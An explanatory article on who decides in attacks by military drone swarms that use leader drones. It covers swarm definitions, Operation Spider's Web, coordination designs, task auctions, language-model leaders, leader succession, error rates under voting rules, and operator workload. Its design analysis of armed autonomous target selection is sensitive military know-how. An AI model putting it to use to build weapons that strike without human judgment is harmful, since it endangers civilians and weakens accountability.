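# Human authority over military drone swarms that delegate decisions to leader drones

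## Drone swarms, leader drones and the decisions in an attack

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate towards a common task. Armed forces want swarms because many cheap aircraft can search a wide area or overwhelm an air defence, and because one person cannot fly dozens of aircraft by hand. The operator, who commands and monitors the swarm, gives the whole group a single order, and the drones work out which of them does what. In some designs one drone, the leader drone, makes most of these assignments and sends instructions to the others, its followers. If the drones are armed, those instructions can determine which drone strikes which target. How much of the attack the human has decided then depends on the details of the particular swarm.

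At least eleven states had announced military swarm research by 2021, according to Hälterlein's *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (2025). Live-fire trials have since shown swarms working to some extent, but neither Russia nor Ukraine has used them on a meaningful scale in their war, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

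### What makes a group of drones a swarm

*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, uses coordination as its test for a swarm, meaning that the robots must adjust their actions to one another in pursuit of a shared goal. It found that experts disagreed about the minimum size, with some accepting two robots and others wanting at least forty. Many drone light shows do not meet the coordination test. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, but an external computer commanded each one and the drones made no decisions themselves. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) applies much the same test to weapons. It classes an attack by many systems at once, without communication and coordination within the group, as at most a "proto-swarm".

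Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web falls on that side of the line. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's Security Service launched small attack drones from cargo trucks parked near Russian air bases and hit bombers and radar aircraft at four of them. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 100 drones, reportedly with one pilot each. In *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), an address on the evening of the attack, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy spoke of 117 drones and "a corresponding number of drone operators".

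The pilots worked from outside Russia. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes video and commands travelling over Russian mobile networks while autopilot software kept each drone stable through the delays. The defence publisher Janes thinks the pilots probably took manual control only near the targets. Neither account describes the drones exchanging data or dividing the parked aircraft among themselves. People coordinated the attack, and in Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025), Vasyl Malyuk, the head of Ukraine's Security Service, says that each operative handled one sector and did not know about the others' work. RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like", a term that describes its effect on the airfields better than how the drones worked.

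Specialists disagree about what counts as a swarm, and some definitions exclude groups that follow a leader drone. In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, Bates and Quick (2025) exclude both leader-follower teams and a hundred drones controlled by one person. They reserve the term for groups that spread decisions across many members, so that no single loss can stop the group. They have a commercial interest, since Bates runs a company that licenses software for such systems, but Verbruggen reports that many swarm roboticists also exclude centrally directed groups. RUSI, by contrast, uses "swarm" for any set of software and hardware that lets a single operator control many platforms.

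The strict definition of a swarm is too narrow for examining who decides in an attack. It excludes groups in which a leader drone assigns targets to thirty followers, even though the leader makes choices that thirty pilots would otherwise make. The loose definition is too broad because it includes thirty separate flights planned by one operator with one app, even though the operator may have picked every target.

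### Leader drones, orchestration software and people in charge

"Swarm leader" can mean a drone, a program on a laptop or a human being.

In the leader-follower model that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, engineers designate one robot as leader, and the followers might only keep formation with it. But the leader can also act as a tactical planner. In that case, a human makes the broad decisions, such as which locations and targets are of interest, and the leader drone assigns the robots their tasks and routes. Other swarms have several leaders or none.

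Orchestration software does similar work to a leader drone, but usually from the operator's station. It turns one order into tasks for many drones, without needing any drone to lead the others. RUSI gives the example of one operator using a mission-planning app to direct tens of fixed-wing drones on a long-range strike. Software on the ground needs a working link to reach the drones, whereas a leader drone flies with its followers.

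The people involved are the commander, who decides that the attack will take place, and the operator, who runs the swarm. One person may do both. Military doctrine, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli summarise it, treats command as authority vested in an individual member of the armed forces. A leader drone has no such authority and leads only in the sense that other machines act on its messages. It is therefore clearer to use "leader" only for machines and to call the people "commander" and "operator".

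### The steps of an attack

An attack involves several decisions, and in a swarm they need not all fall to the same person or machine.

| Step | What it settles | How a person does it | How a machine does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Whether something is there | An analyst studies reconnaissance images | Drones search an area and report objects |
| Identify | What the object is | An operator recognises a tank on video | Recognition software matches the image to a type |
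| Select | Which object to strike | A commander names it | A leader drone picks among objects that fit the order |
| Authorise | Whether force is permissible | A commander approves one target, or any target within set limits | Software can only check a target against limits that a human approved |
| Assign | Which drone goes | An operator picks one | A leader drone compares distance and payload |
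| Strike | The moment of impact or release | A pilot steers the drone in | A program sets off the warhead |
| Call off | Whether to stop | An operator orders the drones back | A drone breaks off when its time or area runs out |

Authorisation is the exception in the table because the word here means a human decision. A designer can change when the human makes that decision and how much it covers, but a machine that "authorises" a strike is applying permission that a person gave earlier.

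Real designs divide these decisions between the operator and the swarm. In one arrangement that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, the operator chooses the target and authorises the swarm to attack it, and the swarm chooses which of its members will strike. In CODE, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the vehicles recommended actions, and a human supervisor could approve or reject them or send the group to collect more data. The machine can also be responsible for stopping an attack. US policy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises, requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time and area to end it or ask the operator before continuing.

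The division of labour predates machines. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point to the targeteer, a trained specialist who analyses and nominates targets. By nominating one target and passing over others, the targeteer limits what the commander sees. A leader drone that reports five vehicles out of nine limits the commander's view in a similar way, but it does so faster, and nobody may be in a position to ask about the other four.

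Selecting a target is easy to confuse with assigning a drone to attack it. If a commander names one radar station, the choice between sending drone 7 or drone 12 may affect the blast, but not what the swarm attacks. If the order instead covers any armoured vehicle inside a given area for the next hour, the commander has set mission limits (the area, the time, the kinds of target and the amount of force) and authorised the attack before anyone has found a target. When the leader drone then sends drone 7 to a particular vehicle, it also selects that vehicle, and with it the people inside and nearby. It does this with the same code that only assigned drones under the first order.

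### Authority, control, judgment and responsibility

Arguments about "human control" of swarms often confuse authority, control, judgment and responsibility. Authority is the right to decide. Control is the power to affect what happens; Verbruggen defines it as the extent of human influence on the outcome of the mission. Judgment means weighing the particular case, such as a truck on a road with people beside it, and responsibility means answering for the result. Military doctrine adds to the confusion by also defining "control" as a form of authority, the kind a commander exercises over part of what subordinate units do.

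Spider's Web shows that people can have authority over a drone without being able to control it. Zelenskyy said in his evening address that he had authorised the operation a year and a half earlier, and pilots controlled the drones on the day. But some drones lost their signal, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*. Those drones switched to a pre-planned route with the help of AI, and their warheads went off automatically when they reached their targets. Once a drone lost its link, everyone from the pilot to the president kept whatever right they had to break off its attack, but none of them had the means. The Security Service doesn't say how many drones this happened to, and CSIS found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes with AI targeting, but losing the signal was enough to remove human control. An enemy who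 hijacks a drone's link, by contrast, gains control without any authority.

An operator can have both authority and control without exercising judgment. Verbruggen warns that an operator may make the final decision to strike without being meaningfully engaged, because they have lost track of the situation or accepted a machine's recommendation without examining it. The Congressional Research Service explains that, under US policy, human judgment over the use of force requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

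People who accept an order to the whole swarm as sufficient tend to rely on the commander's judgment beforehand, when the commander studies the area, the hour and the likely presence of civilians, and sets limits accordingly. Their opponents reply that nobody can weigh a case that does not exist yet, such as a vehicle that drives into the area forty minutes later. The dispute is partly factual, about how well a commander can foresee what the swarm will meet, and partly about what counts as judgment.

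*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, separates responsibility from authority. Authority covers what a commander must do before launching an autonomous weapon, and accountability covers the reporting and investigation that follow an unintended strike. The two still depend on each other. According to the Lieber Institute account, responsibility under the law of armed conflict rests on a foreseeable human decision, so it is harder to assign when no person made the choice that went wrong.

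### In, on and out of the loop

Human control over a weapon is usually described by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the weapon senses, decides and acts. The Congressional Research Service matches these labels to the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human "in the loop" is semi-autonomous and engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A weapon with a human "on the loop" selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. A weapon with a human "out of the loop" is an autonomous weapon system that, once activated, needs no further human action to select and engage targets.

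The labels work reasonably well for one missile and one target. Deveraux still considers them misleading, and quotes the US Air Force officer Joseph Chapa, who says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". A human who did not approve the final strike may still have chosen the weapon, the place and the time. Deveraux concludes that humans are always in control of such weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. This argument is too broad, because if the loop includes the designers, every weapon ever built has a human in the loop, and the label cannot be used to tell weapons apart.

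A swarm makes the difficulty worse. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli observe that debates about autonomous weapons have mostly assumed one operator with one or a few weapons, and they consider direct control of each unit in a swarm impossible. In a swarm attack, the labels for human control can all apply at once, each to a different decision. Suppose an operator orders twenty drones to attack a column of twelve vehicles. A human selected the column, which looks like a "specific target group", so the swarm could pass as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop. But the leader drone decides which vehicles the drones hit first and whether they hit the last truck at all, and the human is out of the loop for those choices. If the operator can also recall the whole swarm, the human is on the loop for the attack as a whole, but may be unable to spare a particular truck.

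### The legal duties in brief

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, consists mainly of the 1949 Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I of 1977. The Lieber Institute piece stresses that its rules on attack bind a commander who uses a swarm exactly as they bind one who orders an artillery strike. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The duty to cancel or suspend is hard to meet once the signal is lost, so the choices made before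 launch matter more.

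## What a leader drone decides for the others

How much control over an attack passes from people to a leader drone depends on how engineers organise the swarm and which jobs they give the leader.

### Four ways of organising a swarm

The usual list of four designs comes from Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, who set it out in a 2014 report and again in the War on the Rocks article *Commanding the Swarm*. Verbruggen uses the same four designs, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli adapt them.

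Under centralised control, all the drones report to one planner, which gives each drone its task. The planner has the fullest picture, so it can find a good-enough plan quickly, and people can plan the swarm's behaviour in advance more easily than with a leaderless design. But the reports and instructions need a lot of bandwidth, and an enemy who destroys or hijacks the planner may stop or capture the whole swarm. Scharre adds that detailed central plans can be brittle in a fast-changing battle even when the links are good. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the planner to air traffic control, which decides the order of landings and leaves the flying to the pilots. In a swarm, the planner is itself one of the robots. If a person tasked each drone individually instead, they write, the group would arguably no longer be a swarm.

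Hierarchical control adds squad leaders, each of which directs a few drones and takes instructions from a higher-level controller. The swarm copes better with broken links, but orders take longer to arrive as the group grows. Verbruggen classes this design as centralised because a planner still hands out the tasks, while Scharre at one point classes "squad commanders" as decentralised because they move decisions closer to the fighting. Verbruggen's grouping is more useful for asking who decides, since in both of her centralised designs an investigator could identify the machine that gave a follower its task.

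Drones that coordinate by consensus have no leader. They exchange messages and choose a plan by voting or by auction. This works over low-bandwidth links, and losing any single drone would not stop the group. However, each drone acts on local information, and there may be no drone with complete information.

In emergent coordination, each drone reacts to its neighbours, as birds in a flock do, or to traces that other drones leave in the environment, as termites do when they build. This can work without radio messages, which an enemy could jam. But the swarm may need many rounds of adjustment to reach a good solution, and people can rarely predict what it will do.

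*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) compared the two leaderless designs in a simulation. The drones had to fill the positions of a formation, some of which mattered more than others. In the emergent design, each drone broadcast a claim to its position, and the claim faded like an ant's scent trail if the drone stopped sending it. The other design used an auction. The researchers then destroyed drones at random without notifying the survivors. After losing half its members, the emergent swarm restored 90% of the high-priority formation in 96% of runs. The auction was faster, with a median of 128 time steps against 186, and after a loss of three quarters it recovered in 88% of runs against 71%. Both designs relied on messages between drones, so the comparison doesn't cover radio silence, where emergent coordination should have its main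 advantage.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked a slightly different set of designs on resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and how much influence the operator kept. No design came first on all five. Simple designs with a central controller tended to be predictable but fragile, while designs that left more to the swarm were resilient but harder to steer. They based the ranking on literature, interviews and a focus group because no military swarm was in operational use at the time.

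Scharre credits central planning with reaching a workable plan sooner, while Ekelhof and Persi Paoli associate it with delay. They are timing different things. One planner with all the data can work out an answer faster than fifty drones that must negotiate, but sending every drone its instructions then takes more time.

A swarm can change how it coordinates during a mission. Scharre thinks the best swarm would use central planning when it had the bandwidth and decentralise when it did not. A commander might then approve an attack while a central leader was assigning tasks, and find an hour later that the drones were assigning them by auction. Scharre also suggests dividing the human work, so that one person monitors the vehicles, another sets goals and a third approves high-risk actions such as the use of force. Designers could therefore build a swarm that plans its own routes without a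 leader but still waits for a person's approval before each strike.

### The leader's four jobs

A leader drone can guide flight, relay messages, assign tasks, and identify or select targets. Engineers can give all four jobs to one drone or divide them among several. Only some of these jobs affect what the swarm attacks.

In flight, the textbook leader-follower rule gives each follower a fixed offset from the leader:

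*follower's position = leader's position + follower's offset*

Follower i's assigned position at time t is p_i(t) = p_L(t) + d_i, where p_L(t) is the leader's position and d_i is the follower's offset. A follower with an offset of 20 metres behind and 10 metres to the left recalculates that point as the leader moves and flies to it. The calculation includes nothing about objects on the ground, so the follower cannot choose one truck over another. If the leader flies to a target, the followers arrive there too, but the person or software that set the leader's destination chose the target.

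Relaying messages involves no targeting choice either, but it affects who can intervene. *Intelligent Swarm* (Adoni, Fareedh and colleagues, 2024) describes a swarm designed for civil survey work, in which the leader passes messages between the ground station and the other drones. The paper calls this decentralised because the drones do not depend on the ground station to coordinate, but messages between followers also go through the leader. If an armed swarm worked this way, an order to break off would reach the followers only while some drone was relaying messages.

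The leader in the same design also assigns tasks. When the operator submits a job, the leader checks which followers have spare computing capacity, splits the job into tasks and sends them out. If a follower fails, the leader reassigns its tasks to others in an order that depends on the operator's priorities. A more recent design, *LAEI* (2026), has a "mothership" that gives each drone a goal and swaps goals between pairs of drones to improve the plan. Each drone still chooses its own next movement. In both designs the leader decides which drone does what, but whether it also decides what the swarm attacks depends on where the list of tasks comes from.

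The clearest example of a leader that selects is the civil search system in *CoNav-UAV* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which was tested in simulated cities. The operator gives a short description of a target's appearance, its surroundings and its rough location. A high-flying leader uses a vision-language model (software that interprets images and text together) to search its view for matching objects. It queues the candidates and sends a low-flying follower to the first one. It also decides when the mission is over.

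The follower receives only a pair of coordinates. It uses its camera to avoid walls, and its training rewarded it for getting closer to that location without colliding. It never receives the operator's description, so it cannot detect that the leader has sent it to the wrong object. In an attack, the equivalent leader would find, identify and select the targets, assign drones to them and call off strikes, while the follower would only fly to the coordinates it was given.

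Two design choices in CoNav-UAV show how human judgment can enter such a leader long before a mission. The queue depends both on how confident the leader is that an object matches and on how efficiently the follower can reach it. A less certain match could therefore come before a better one because it lies on the way. The other choice is the score that the designers use to improve the leader:

*score = targets reached ÷ targets present − penalties*

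The designers assign a weight to each penalty, which covers false dispatches, collisions, wasted searching and moving back and forth. Suppose there are four true targets and each false dispatch subtracts 0.1 from the score. Reaching one more target adds 0.25, so the score still rises if the leader first sends the follower to two wrong objects. That may be sensible in a search for a missing person. If someone built an armed system on the same pattern, the weight would determine how many wrong strikes one correct strike could offset, and an engineer would have chosen it without knowing who would be in the area.

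### Task auctions

Many leaderless swarms assign tasks by auction. The version in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) works roughly as follows. Each robot calculates a bid for every task, and closer tasks get higher bids. It claims the task with its highest bid, if that bid beats every other bid it has heard of for the task, and tells the other robots. If it later learns of a higher bid, it gives the task up and bids again.

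Take three drones and three sites to photograph, at these distances:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 km | 3 km | 7 km |
| Drone B | 1 km | 4 km | 6 km |
| Drone C | 5 km | 2 km | 4 km |

Each bid is 10 minus the drone's distance from the site. Drone A bids 8 for site 1, drone B bids 9 for site 1, and drone C bids 8 for site 2. After the drones exchange bids, A gives up site 1 because B's bid is higher. A's bid for site 2 would be 7, which doesn't beat C's 8. A therefore takes site 3 with a bid of 3, so every site has one drone.

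The result is not the best available. The drones fly 10 km in all. They would have flown 8 km if A had gone to site 2, B to site 1 and C to site 3. A planner that compared every combination would have found this, but the number of combinations grows so fast that the problem can be hard even with a few drones, as *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) explains. Another advantage of auctions, according to the same paper, is that they can produce a plan without conflicts even when the drones have different information. A widely used type, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, lets each drone bid for a series of tasks. It guarantees a total score at least half the best possible, according to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026). In the three-drone example, the drones score 20 out of a possible 22.

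These guarantees cover efficiency and avoiding duplicate work, but not whether anyone should carry out the tasks.

An auction can also have a leader. In *Hierarchical Task Offloading and Trajectory Optimization in Low-Altitude Intelligent Networks* (2025), the drones send their bids to a central auctioneer, which awards the tasks. Whether one machine decides therefore depends on how the swarm runs its auction.

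### When assignment becomes target selection

If the three sites are radar stations that the commander has named as targets, the auction only determines which drones attack which station. The swarm attacks the same three stations whatever the bids are.

Suppose instead that the commander has approved five stations and sent three drones, each of which can make one strike. The stations at sites 4 and 5 are 9 km from every drone, so they attract the lowest bids and are not hit. The bidding formula therefore chooses which three stations the swarm hits, though only from the five that the commander approved. If the drones started from the other side of the area, the formula would choose different stations.

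In a third version, the commander authorises attacks on any radar within a given area instead of naming a station. Recognition software adds objects to the task list as the drones find them, so each object becomes a possible target before any drone has bid on it. If there are more drones than objects, the software alone determines what the swarm attacks. If there are fewer, both the software and the bids determine it.

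To find out whether a swarm selects targets, an investigator would need to ask who or what wrote the task list, and whether different bids would have changed which object the swarm destroyed. In the third case, an investigator who examined only the auction would miss the most important choice.

The swarm's choice of target also depends on what the bids measure. If they measure only distance, the swarm will attack the nearer of two radars, even if that one is beside a farmhouse and the other is in an empty field. Designers can include other factors, as in *Hierarchical Task Offloading*, where each bid is a weighted combination of expected energy use and expected success. An engineer could in principle add a number for people nearby, but somebody would then have to decide how many extra kilometres the drones should fly to avoid endangering a bystander, and the operator might never see that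 number.

### Language models as leaders

In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli considered it unreasonable to expect a swarm to carry out an order such as "take that hill". A swarm could follow a simple order, such as to go to an area and look for red things, but a programmer first had to define "red thing". Language models have since made it possible to give a swarm orders in ordinary words. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, 2026) describes a system in which a user states an objective and a language model operates the drones to carry it out. Iannoli tested six models on four simulated missions and found both potential and limits. For dependable behaviour, the model needed additional support, including a standard interface to the drones.

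Plain-language orders shift the decision about what a term means from a programmer to the model. A programmer who defined "red thing" fixed its meaning before the flight. If an operator instead asks for "vehicles near the bridge", the model must decide what counts as near, and it may do so after launch. The operator's and the model's interpretations can both be reasonable and still cover different vehicles.

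*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using multimodal language models to control four simulated drones. In the first, a single model flew all four. In the second, a leader model wrote an instruction for each drone, such as to go to a particular sign and read it, and a separate model flew that drone. The tasks were to find a car by its number plate, find a matching sign, and read three numbers and follow the sign that showed their sum.

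Every model that the team used without extra training did better as a leader. Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate rose from 50% to 93.3%, and GPT-5's from 13.3% to 60%. Part of the reason was speed. A slow model that has to calculate four movements at once holds up the whole group, whereas a leader can compute while its followers fly. Some of the gain also came from better piloting, because the followers always ran Gemini Robotics-ER 2, whichever model led them. The fairest comparison is therefore Gemini Robotics-ER 2 with itself, which improved less, from 53.3% to 76.7%.

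On the hardest task, only two models succeeded in more than 40% of the runs, and in all their successes the correct sum appeared in their instructions. The other leaders often reached the right place by chance, without working it out. An operator who saw only that the drone had arrived could not have told whether the leader had found the correct sum.

The system also divides identification differently from CoNav-UAV. In the number-plate task, the leader decides which drone goes to which car, but the follower reads the plate and declares that it has arrived. Song and colleagues' leader recognises the object itself and sends coordinates. Both systems have a leader and followers, so a reader can't tell from that description alone whether the leader or a follower identified the object.

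Leadership can also move between drones in a swarm. *RALLY* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates drones that must cover several regions while avoiding a pursuer. Each drone uses a language model to propose a region, and trained software then gives the drone one of three roles. A "Commander" aims for the region with the highest return for itself. A "Coordinator" gives priority to the Commander's choice when necessary, and an "Executor" mostly follows the Coordinator but can fall back on its own plan. Each drone settles on a final region after exchanging proposals with its neighbours. The Commander is a software role, unrelated to the human commander.

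The software reassigns these roles as conditions change, without any person's approval, so the leader might change within a minute. Wang and colleagues argue that messages in words are easier to interpret than the strings of numbers that other learning systems exchange. Such messages could help an investigator reconstruct what the drones proposed to one another, but they would be weaker evidence of why, since a model can write a plausible recommendation for a choice it reached in some other way.

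### Replacing a lost leader

A swarm that depends on a leader needs a way to replace it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention two simple rules: pass control to the drone with the lowest tail number, or to the one flying highest. Both work only if the next drone has the equipment to lead. The operator can know the order of succession before launch if it follows tail numbers, but not if it depends on how high each drone is flying at the time.

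Other designs choose a new leader through something closer to an election. In *A Bio-Inspired Leader-based Energy Management System for Drone Fleets* (2025), a leader with a low battery requests the remaining charge of the other drones, selects the best candidate and announces the result. This doesn't work if the leader suddenly crashes, because the leader has to run the process itself. In *SwarmUpdate* (2025), if a leader doesn't respond within a time limit, the drones in its group appoint another. Adoni and colleagues keep a standby leader in the air to monitor regular signals from the active one. When the signals stop or show a fault, the standby takes over and then notifies the followers. None of these procedures includes a step for a person to approve the new leader.

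In some designs, people have a role in a change of leader, usually beforehand or when something goes wrong. In *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (2025), the operator names the backup leader before the mission, and the handover is then immediate. *Design of a Formation Control System to Assist Human Operators* (2025) describes a group of robotic blimps that changes leader automatically unless the old leader cannot see the new one. The operator then has to turn the old leader until it can.

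These are all civil or general-purpose designs, and they have good reason not to wait for approval of a new leader. A survey swarm would waste its batteries hovering while it waited, and the operator may be unreachable when the leader fails. Letting software choose the successor does little harm if the leader only guides the formation. But if the leader selects targets, its successor views them from a different position, perhaps with a different camera, and may identify objects differently even when it runs the same program. A commander who approved an attack based on the first leader's tests would need to know that its possible successors had passed them too. Naming the backup in advance makes that check possible without slowing the handover.

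Designers must also decide what happens to the old leader's instructions when another drone takes over. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (2025) describes the approach used in CADRE, a NASA project to send a team of small robots to the Moon. Every robot carries the planning software, but only the leader's copy is active. When the leader changes, the robots delete the tasks that the old one set, and the new leader makes a new plan without needing any information from its predecessor. Adoni and colleagues instead use a shared file that lets the standby leader continue the mission. In LAEI, drones that stop receiving guidance from the mothership keep their last valid assignment and continue on their own.

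Each approach would have a different drawback in an armed swarm. A fresh plan could put an object back on the target list after the operator had told the old leader to spare it, if that instruction was stored only on the lost drone. A shared file would preserve the instruction, but also the old leader's mistakes. Followers that keep their last assignment may attack a target that a working leader would have dropped. If broken links split the swarm in two, each half could appoint its own leader.

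### Errors by leaders, votes and shared software

A group of drones may make fewer mistakes than a single leader, depending on how the drones combine their judgments and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a civilian lorry is parked in the area of an attack, and each drone has a 5% chance of misidentifying it as a military vehicle. If the leader alone decides, the chance of a wrong identification is 5% regardless of the number of followers, because their identifications are not used.

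Now let five drones examine the lorry and vote, and assume that their errors are independent, so that one drone's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong:

*10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012*

Suppose five drones each have a 5% chance of mistaking a lorry for a target, and their errors are independent. If the leader decides alone, the chance of an error is 5%. If a strike requires a majority vote, the chance falls to about 0.12%, roughly a fortieth of the leader's error rate. If any one drone may trigger a strike, the lorry is safe only when all five are right, so the chance of an error is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The drones and their software are the same in each case.

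Assuming that the drones err independently is optimistic. Suppose that half of each drone's error comes from a fault that all five share, such as training images that never included this type of lorry. This fault makes all five wrong together in 2.5% of cases, and voting cannot correct it. In the other cases, each drone errs independently about 2.6% of the time, so its total error rate is still 5%. The majority is then wrong in about 2.5% of cases, nearly all of them caused by the shared fault.

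| Who decides | Independent errors | Half the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 5% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 0.12% | 2.5% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 14% |
| All five must agree | less than 0.0001% | 2.5% |

Out of 1,000 such lorries, the leader would misidentify about 50. A majority vote would misidentify about one if the errors were independent and about 25 if half were shared. Adding drones would not reduce the 25 by much, because drones with the same fault would all vote the same way. Requiring all five to agree doesn't solve this either, and it would make the swarm miss more real military vehicles. If each drone independently fails to recognise 5% of them, the swarm would pass over about 23%.

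The any-one rule's error rate falls from 23% to 14% when errors are shared, because the drones' mistakes more often coincide, but it is still the worst rule in the table. A leaderless swarm follows this rule by default if each drone may act on its own identification. If twenty drones examined the same lorry and made independent errors, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would get it wrong. Removing the leader can therefore make a swarm more dangerous to bystanders as well as harder to disable.

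A leader drone could also collect the followers' identifications and act only on a majority vote, which would give it the majority's error rate. The followers would need to look at the object themselves and have some idea of what they are looking for. CoNav-UAV's follower receives only coordinates, so it could not contribute a vote.

Shared faults are likely because it is cheaper to put one program on many drones than to write several. A swarm that sends software updates to all its members, as SwarmUpdate's does, may spread an error with them. Park and colleagues found that when a single model flew all four drones, two of the weaker models often gave every drone the same movement, even though each drone had a different view. One model did this in 75% of its movement commands and the other in 43%. The problem disappeared when a separate copy of the model flew each drone using that drone's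 own camera. But an object that reliably fooled one copy would probably fool the others.

The same arithmetic applies to a human check. An operator who looks at the image and catches four out of five of the leader's false identifications would cut the error rate from 5% to 1%. If the screen shows only the leader's label and a confidence score, the operator has no independent evidence to check the label against, and the rate will stay close to 5% however carefully they read the screen.

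## Controlling the swarm as a whole or each drone

An operator can catch a leader drone's mistake only if the swarm is designed to require the operator's decision while there is still time to check the leader's choice. Designs vary widely in how often they require a decision. One swarm might need a person's approval before every impact, while another might need only a single order in the morning.

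### Five levels of human decision

| The human decides on | Example | What the human knows when deciding | What the machines settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike | "Hit that launcher now" | The object and its surroundings at that moment, as far as the images show them | The flight, and often which drone goes |
| Each target | "Destroy that launcher" | The object and its surroundings at the time of approval | Which drones strike, when and from where |
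| A named group of targets | "Destroy the vehicles in that column" | The group, but perhaps not every vehicle in it | Which vehicles to hit, in what order, and which ones still belong to the column |
| Any target of a kind within an area and time | "Destroy any launcher in this valley before noon" | The area, its usual traffic and how well the software did in tests, but no particular target | Finding, identifying and selecting each target |
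| Only the mission's aim | "Keep the crossing open for our troops" | The purpose and the general situation | All of that, and also what counts as a target |

A commander who approves each strike or target is using unit-level control, while one whose order specifies only a kind of target, or only an aim, is using swarm-level control. An order to attack a named column falls between the two, because the commander addresses the whole swarm but still chooses what it attacks.

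Approving a target differs from approving a strike mainly in timing. Suppose an operator approves a rocket launcher as a target at 10:00, a bus stops beside it at 10:09, and the drones arrive at 10:12. An operator who must also approve the strike itself has a chance to see the bus, but if the design requires approval only of the target, nobody has to look again after 10:00.

Human control changes most when an order names a kind of target instead of particular objects. The commander then approves only a description, and software determines which objects fit it. Whether the law requires a human decision on each target is a separate question.

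An order that gives only an aim leaves even the description of targets open to interpretation. In War on the Rocks, Scharre uses the example of paratroopers scattered across Normandy on D-Day to suggest that guidance as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you" can convey a commander's intent. Soldiers can follow this guidance because they already know not to shoot a farmer, even though he isn't dressed like them. A program that applied the sentence literally would not make that exception. A language model might infer it, but the model would then be deciding whom the order spares.

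### Why armed forces give orders to the whole swarm

The main reason to control the swarm as a whole is staffing. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, DARPA has described at least one operator per aircraft as the norm for military drones. At that ratio, a hundred cheap drones need at least a hundred trained people, which cancels much of the saving from using cheap drones. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) describe industry's ambition to have one soldier command 150 or more machines instead of one.

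Taranta's team, at the defence company Northrop Grumman, explains the problem partly through "command complexity", which measures how an operator's work grows with the number of robots. If the robots work independently, forty of them need ten times as many commands as four. If they must coordinate, the work can grow faster. An operator pushing a box with two vehicles, for instance, has to keep switching between them to hold it straight. An order to the whole group avoids this growth because it takes one command however many robots there are.

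Unit-level control also needs more bandwidth, which, as Verbruggen notes, battlefields often lack.

These are good reasons to stop flying each drone by hand but weaker reasons to stop approving each target, although arguments for swarms often fail to distinguish the two. *GURU* itself proposes that people stop piloting continuously and instead set intent and constraints, handle exceptions and give authorisation. An armed force could leave all the flying to the swarm and still have a person approve every target, if that person had enough time.

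### How many drones one person can handle

Engineers estimate an operator's capacity with a measure called fan-out. Taranta and colleagues trace it to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a drone can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it:

*drones per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

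If a drone can work alone for 45 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle four drones. While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to attend to three others.

To reach forty drones, a designer could raise the neglect time to 585 seconds, nearly ten minutes, or cut the interaction time to about 1.2 seconds. Either change counts as an improvement under the formula. In an armed swarm, however, a drone may operate unattended for ten minutes because it selects targets without asking the operator, and an interaction may take 1.2 seconds because the operator hardly looks. Fan-out is therefore a poor measure of human control unless the "acceptable minimum" includes a minimum of human judgment.

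If each of the forty drones reports one candidate target a minute, an operator who does nothing else has 1.5 seconds for each. If examining a candidate properly takes 15 seconds, one person can examine four a minute, so the swarm needs ten people. A leader drone could merge reports of the same vehicle. If that reduced the forty reports to ten, the operator would have six seconds for each, still less than the 15 needed.

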